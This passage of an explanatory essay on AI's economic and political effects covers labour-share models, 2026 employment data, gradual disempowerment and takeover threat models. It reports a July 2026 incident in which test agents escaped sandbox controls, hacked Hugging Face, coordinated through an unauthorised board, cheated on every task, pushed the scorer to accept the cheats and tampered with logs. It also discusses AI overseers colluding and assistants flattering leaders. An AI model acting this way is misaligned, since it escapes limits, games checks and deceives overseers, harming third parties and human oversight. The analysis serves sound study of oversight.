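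Physical work is another possible refuge. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines find some things hard that people find easy, such as walking over rough ground. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that computers can never do some essential physical task. Output is then

*Y* = *A* × *C*^(1 − *β*) × *P*^*β*,

where *C* is mental work, *P* is physical work and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. Computers do all the mental work, people do the physical work, and labour's share settles at *β* instead of falling to zero. If *β* is 0.3, workers receive 30% of all income for ever, however many chips there are.

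This result depends largely on the choice of equation, because this form keeps the shares of income constant whatever the quantities of *C* and *P*. If the equation let mental work replace physical work more easily, labour's share would still shrink. The result also requires that machines can never do the task. If robots could do it at great expense, wages would be high because replacing a worker would take a lot of computation and energy, but labour's share would still fall as machines multiplied.

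Brynjolfsson and McAfee call people's wish to deal with other people the strongest reason to expect that human labour will not disappear soon. Audiences go to plays and matches to admire human ability, and regulars return to a bar partly for the company. People still pay to watch human chess players nearly 30 years after Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference if AI offered much better service. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knew them perfectly, never tired and matched the best therapists in the world. Some patients would probably switch. But no amount of computation can supply a human audience, opponent or priest to someone who wants one, so Restrepo's first assumption fails for that work. Nobody knows what share of income people would spend on such services, but if it were a tenth,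 the workers who provided them would receive about a tenth of all income, even with unlimited chips.

### How wages could collapse

Wages could also fall far below their present level. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In this model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computation, a limit that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one reduces the value of the rest.

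While people are the only ones who can do many of the tasks, labour is scarce and wages are high. This ends before machines can do everything. Let *K* be the amount of capital, meaning machines of all kinds, and *L* the amount of labour, both measured by how much work they can do. The model's equations imply that labour stops being scarce when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*).

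With nine units of capital for each unit of labour, that point comes when machines can do 90% of tasks. If they can do 95%, the remaining 5% need only half the workforce. The other half must compete with machines and accept what a machine would earn. Since any worker in the model can do any job, this competition lowers everyone's pay to the same level.

Investment can reverse the fall in wages. If capital grows from nine units to 19, labour stops being scarce when 95% of tasks are automated rather than 90%, and the remaining human tasks again occupy the whole workforce. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

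| Scenario | Which tasks machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, without ever reaching them all | Rise for ever, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Collapse as automation nears completion |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse sooner |
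| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

In the AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual. The outcome depends heavily on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh cite Carlsmith's estimates as a reason to think it does, since a brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. Full automation arrives when machines can do the hardest human task, which could happen well before or well after they exceed the computation of all human brains.

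The collapse differs from Restrepo's finding that total wages rise because the models have different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which people produce everything using only their own skill. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already have plenty of capital to work with, as people in rich countries do today. Workers who left for a zone without AI would need buildings and equipment, and would have to compete for them with people who wanted to build data centres. Restrepo's result therefore does not imply that today's workers will earn at least what they earn now.

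Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources such as minerals worsen the outlook by causing economic stagnation as well as a collapse in wages. Automating research improves the outlook by raising the returns to every input, including labour. Wages could also keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people. Slowing automation would raise wages too, but the economy would forgo a growing fraction of its potential output.

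Falling wages need not leave people without an income, because people, unlike horses, can own machines. But ownership is very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has always owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of all wealth. If 99% of all income came from chips, most of it would go to the chips' owners. Alaska offers a small example of an alternative by putting part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to pay a universal income, or treating computation as a public resource and sharing out its returns. These policies depend on whether people without earning power would still have enough control over governments to get them adopted.

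### Employment up to late 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of these firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models might be able to do.

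They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

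Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and they did not adjust base pay. The declines in employment were largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work.

AI may not be the cause of the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the original finding to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. But they concede that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they control for education, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present their results as a description of what happened, not an estimate of AI's effect.

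Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. A Danish study found no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had made no significant difference to either by 2024, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. The data predate the wide use of agents that can carry out long tasks.

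Many firms have not yet adopted AI. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 22% of firms were using it by the summer of 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. Surveys of American workers have found rates of nearly 50%, partly because an employee who occasionally uses a chatbot counts as a user even if the firm has changed nothing.

None of this evidence can test the models of Restrepo or Korinek and Suh, which describe an economy where AI can do all or nearly all human work. Even if software that could do this had existed at the end of 2025, labour would still have received more than 99% of all income under Restrepo's formula, because on the middle estimate AI chips had only about half a percent as much computing power as human brains. Another decade of steady employment would not show that people are safe either. The number of horses in America was still growing in 1900, after 60 years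 of railways and steam engines.

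## What the crossing would mean for human control and worth

People who live on a dividend or a universal income may earn nothing, but they can still vote, sue and protest, so whether they would keep any real say after the crossing is a separate question from what they would earn. The forecast's brief argument is that once machines do most of the world's thinking, they will make its decisions.

### From thinking to deciding

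People already control machines much stronger than themselves. A farmer on a tractor still chooses which field to plough. People can also control machines that compute more than they do. A weather service's supercomputer does far more arithmetic than the official who decides whether to evacuate a coast, but the official can ignore the forecast or order a second one. To find out who makes a decision, we need to know who sets the goal, who can refuse and who can reverse the outcome, which a total in FLOP/s doesn't measure.

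Arguments that AI will seize power often don't show why greater capability would give AI control over people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do many different things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Whenever someone gains illegitimate power over another person, that person loses. But a gain in power-to can benefit others as well, as when a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and patients grow healthier. More machine computation is a kind of power-to, so it does not by itself take anything away from people.

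Bales then assumes that AI systems will seek power, get it, and not care about human flourishing. He asks which of three losses people would suffer.

| Loss | What it means | When it becomes likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems control what people do, without legitimacy | AI systems want human labour or fear human interference, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | People can no longer build good daily lives | AI systems take resources that people need, or treat even minor interference as a threat |
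| Disenfranchisement | Humanity has no influence on the course of civilisation | AI systems have goals that cover large scales and long periods |

Even on these assumptions, only machines within a certain range of ability would gain from controlling people. Weak systems could not dominate anyone, and very strong ones could do every task better themselves and would have little to fear from people. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone and points out that it may not exist. A system inside it might also prefer trade to force, because people would fight back with whatever other AI they controlled. Bales concludes that the most radical losses require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative.

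### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control even if no machine tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. People who dislike how an institution treats them can strike, resign, emigrate or refuse an order, and this threat restrains the institution between elections.

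As AI takes over people's work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper machines can undersell one that does not, and a government that keeps slow human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement may be sensible, but it weakens this restraint on the institution. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 12%, workers would supply only 12% of the revenue from a flat income tax, however high their wages were.

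The direct means of control weaken too, because voters and ministers find it harder to judge decisions that machines make quickly and for complicated reasons. The losses also reinforce one another. Whoever has economic power can shape culture and politics, and voters in a culture that admires machine efficiency will elect politicians who hand over more control to machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could become effectively irreversible without there being any single moment when machines took over.

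The change may begin before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work expresses values that people working alone would not have chosen, economically important work could drift away from human values while humans still do some of it.

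Countries that depend on oil revenue give the argument some historical support. A ruler who gets most of his revenue from oil can neglect his subjects more safely than one who has to tax them. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post about the work, singled out such states as one of its few concrete examples. But oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway already had a strong parliament when it found large reserves in 1969, and it is still a democracy. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

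Formal authority is a poor guide to who has control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how much anyone pays. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this distinction between formal authority and control to people and AI, and adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A parliament that never overrules its AI advisers but could replace them next year is therefore not permanently disempowered.

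However, British kings did not give up their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual story implausible for a related reason. The story includes many feedback loops that weaken people but none in which people notice and fight back. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI to provoke social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

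This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as automatic. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A general strike, for example, puts little pressure on a government that doesn't need workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's leverage comes from, a revolt would be much more likely to succeed in the early years than after machines had taken over most of the work.

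### Owners, laws and AI advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, doubts that gradual disempowerment can leave everyone powerless. Machines usually own nothing, so if they earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to their owners, who can hire AI to invest it. If machines did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. People would also remain the customers for machine-made films and news, so human tastes would still shape culture.

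Only a few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. According to the notes, if AI reliably does what these leaders intend, truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control, and so few people should be able to agree on how to prevent it. The notes include a guess that a world where AI is reliable but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI. They also suggest that handing over decisions may not always be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that pursued their interests well might get them more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves.

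The weak point of this argument is its assumption that people would choose truthful advisers. The notes themselves describe a world with about 20 leading AI companies in which many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. People who distrust these assistants use AI less, start fewer companies and so control a shrinking share of the economy. Competition in this scenario rewards leaders who stop questioning their assistants, so no one has to deceive them.

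Law offers a different protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, and answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A law could also forbid machines to pass prison sentences, launch weapons or change the law. Such rules can work however much computation the machines do, because a judge can refuse a request without matching it. But a judge who receives a thousand well-argued recommendations a day and has time to read only ten will end up signing the rest without reading them.

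### Whether people can check so much work

Suppose 1,000 agents each make one decision a minute, day and night, for a total of 1.44 million decisions a day. A person who checks one decision a minute for eight hours a day gets through 480, or one in 3,000. That is enough to find a common fault. If 1% of the decisions are bad, the checker will see about five bad ones a day. But if one decision in a million is disastrous, the agents will make more than one disastrous decision a day, and the checker will see one about every six years.

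An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how late people can learn what a large number of agents have done. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running under reduced safeguards and got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

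Engineers had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep each program from affecting anything outside, but about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

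OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they already had been. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour that led to the break-in had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

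The outside investigators faced the same problem of scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote the full report, spent six days at OpenAI, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in eight-hour days, with the work divided equally, each investigator would have had to read about eight a minute. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had also asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry therefore did not cover the weeks in which the behaviour developed.

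These agents were far from controlling OpenAI. People stopped them, investigated and changed the safeguards. The setting was also unusual, since it was a test of hacking skill under reduced safeguards. But the incident involved only 1,200 agents at a company that knew the test was dangerous. A business running a million agents on routine work would have less reason to watch them closely.

The obvious answer is to use AI overseers, whose number can grow with the number of agents. If one overseer checks the work of ten agents, a million agents need 100,000 overseers, and people can concentrate on the cases the overseers flag. This works as long as the overseers do not cooperate with the agents or share their faults, as copies of the same model might. The July incident suggests that agents may find ways to cooperate even when their designers meant to keep them apart. Using models from rival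 companies would help, as would planting known faults to see whether the overseers report them. These tests would show how often overseers miss problems that people can already imagine, but would reveal little about unfamiliar ones.

People could also slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A slower pace would give investigators more time to understand one generation of agents before companies deploy the next, but it would not reduce the number of decisions each person has to check.

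### Control held by a few

"Humans lose control" can mean that nobody has control or that only a few people do. The reply about owners and leaders gives a reason to think it less likely that everyone will lose control, but it doesn't show that people who own no chips and lead no government would keep any.

Sharma emphasises that figures for total capacity don't show who gets access to it. At the crossing, machines would provide one brain-equivalent for every person alive. If ten companies controlled 80% of that, each would direct about 650 million brain-equivalents, and the average of one per person would hide nearly everything that mattered politically. A small number of companies already control most of the capacity used for the most advanced AI. Sharma compares this with the spread of literacy and schooling, which also increased the supply of thought and led to political struggles over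 access.

Concentrated power may be harder to correct than a general loss of human control. Presidents and billionaires would have reason to intervene if they were losing influence to machines along with everyone else, but they would have reason to let the process continue if it gave them more power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and clerks who might refuse orders, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk that machines will escape control, but it may increase the risk that a few people will use them to control everyone else.

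### Whether worth depends on a share of the thinking

Under the forecast, people would not only lose valuable things such as jobs and votes but would themselves matter less. In 1785 Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which something equivalent can replace, from beings with dignity, which nothing can replace. An accountant's work has instrumental value, meaning that it is useful for some purpose, and its price may fall to almost nothing if a machine can do it for a cent. Someone has moral status, by contrast, if others must take that person's interests into account for the person's own sake.

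A person's share of the world's thinking is a strange basis for moral status, because it can change when nothing about the person does. The world's population grew from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022, which halved each person's share of all human thought, but nobody believes that killing someone became half as bad. If adding more human brains does not lower a person's moral status, there is no obvious reason why adding more computer chips would.

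The usual accounts of moral status depend on a being's own characteristics. Jeremy Bentham's test for animals was whether they could suffer, and people could still suffer after machines surpassed them. Others emphasise the ability to reason or to care about the future, which people would also retain. The crossing threatens human standing only if status rises with intelligence and more intelligent beings may override the interests of less intelligent ones. Few people accept this among humans, since it would give a professor more rights than a small child. Many do accept something like it when they justify how they treat animals, and they would find it awkward to object if a superintelligence applied the same reasoning to humans.

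People's claims on resources could shrink even if their status did not. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), discuss machine minds that might get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Someone who aimed only to maximise total well-being would then give nearly everything to the machines. This argument assumes that the machines can feel, which no amount of FLOP/s proves. It also assumes a moral theory under which large gains for some can outweigh the ruin of others, and many philosophers reject such theories.

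### Chess and mathematics

A sense of purpose is more vulnerable than moral status, because many people find purpose in being useful or being the best at something. Chess players have lived with superior machines for almost 30 years. In *Hostages*, Mordecki (2026) writes that Deep Blue's victory in 1997 took away the game's aura as one of humanity's most important intellectual activities and left it "nothing more than a game". If so, people kept playing despite the loss of prestige. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, although many of those accounts must be inactive. Professional tournaments ban computer help.

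In his paper, Ernesto Mordecki, a mathematician in Uruguay, compares his profession to a house that intruders have taken over while its inhabitants hardly noticed. He writes that mathematicians have handed over their capacity to think about a problem and the joy of finding an idea that solves it, and that there is no turning back.

He then says that society needs mathematics for technology, culture, education and research. Whether it needs mathematicians is a harder question. Drawing on an essay by William Thurston, he argues that people can understand mathematics deeply only if they do research, asking new questions and trying to answer them. Besides theorems, research therefore produces the people who can preserve the subject, teach it and advise those who use it.

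Mordecki recognizes the limits of this argument from usefulness. He says that employers, not mathematicians, will decide whether the profession continues, and that engineers and computer scientists may be able to improve AI without mathematicians. If machines could also teach mathematics and check its applications, the argument would no longer establish that society needs people who understand it. Mordecki considers firm conclusions premature. His proposals include judging mathematicians by the quality of their work rather than the number of their papers, and having mathematics departments run their own AI models, independent of companies. He also wants mathematicians to learn to lead their work with AI, rather than only read and digest what it produces.

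Mathematics is harder to reserve for humans than chess. Nobody needs the result of a chess game, so players can exclude computers. A proof can be useful whether a person or a machine finds it, and a university that pays for proofs will be tempted to buy the cheaper ones. People could still do mathematics to understand it, just as hikers climb hills that have a road to the top. That would preserve the joy Mordecki describes, but it might not preserve the salaries that let thousands of people spend their lives on mathematics. Someone whose purpose came from proving what nobody had proved before would lose more than someone who just enjoyed the work.

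### Machines as heirs

Some people expect machines to take humanity's place and welcome the prospect. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would outgrow their makers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI, not fear it. If species is morally irrelevant, a future full of machines that love, discover and enjoy things could be as good as one full of humans, or better. Parents do not usually feel that their lives have failed when their children surpass them. The economist Robin Hanson adds that biological descendants would also come to hold values that people today dislike, so the future would become unfamiliar even without machines.

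All this assumes that the heirs have experiences. Bostrom uses the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a possible future of astonishing technology with nobody in it who can benefit. This could happen even if the heirs were intelligent, since a system might prove theorems and run factories without feeling anything. Uploads might be safer heirs in this respect, at least for those who accept that an uploaded person is still a person.

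Machines that succeed humans could be conscious and still have worthless aims. Children learn much of what they value from the people who raise them, while a machine's goals depend on its training, which may not produce what its developers intended. The comparison with parents and children also fails because children normally take over as their parents age, without anyone pushing the parents out. Even if machine minds would live wonderful lives, that would be a reason to let some exist, but it would not justify depriving living people of their homes or their say. A few thousand people at AI companies have no obvious right to make that choice for the other eight billion.

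The belief that machines deserve more control could also spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical in which people who profit from giving machines more control gradually come to believe this. Some of them decide they are in no position to judge an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips.
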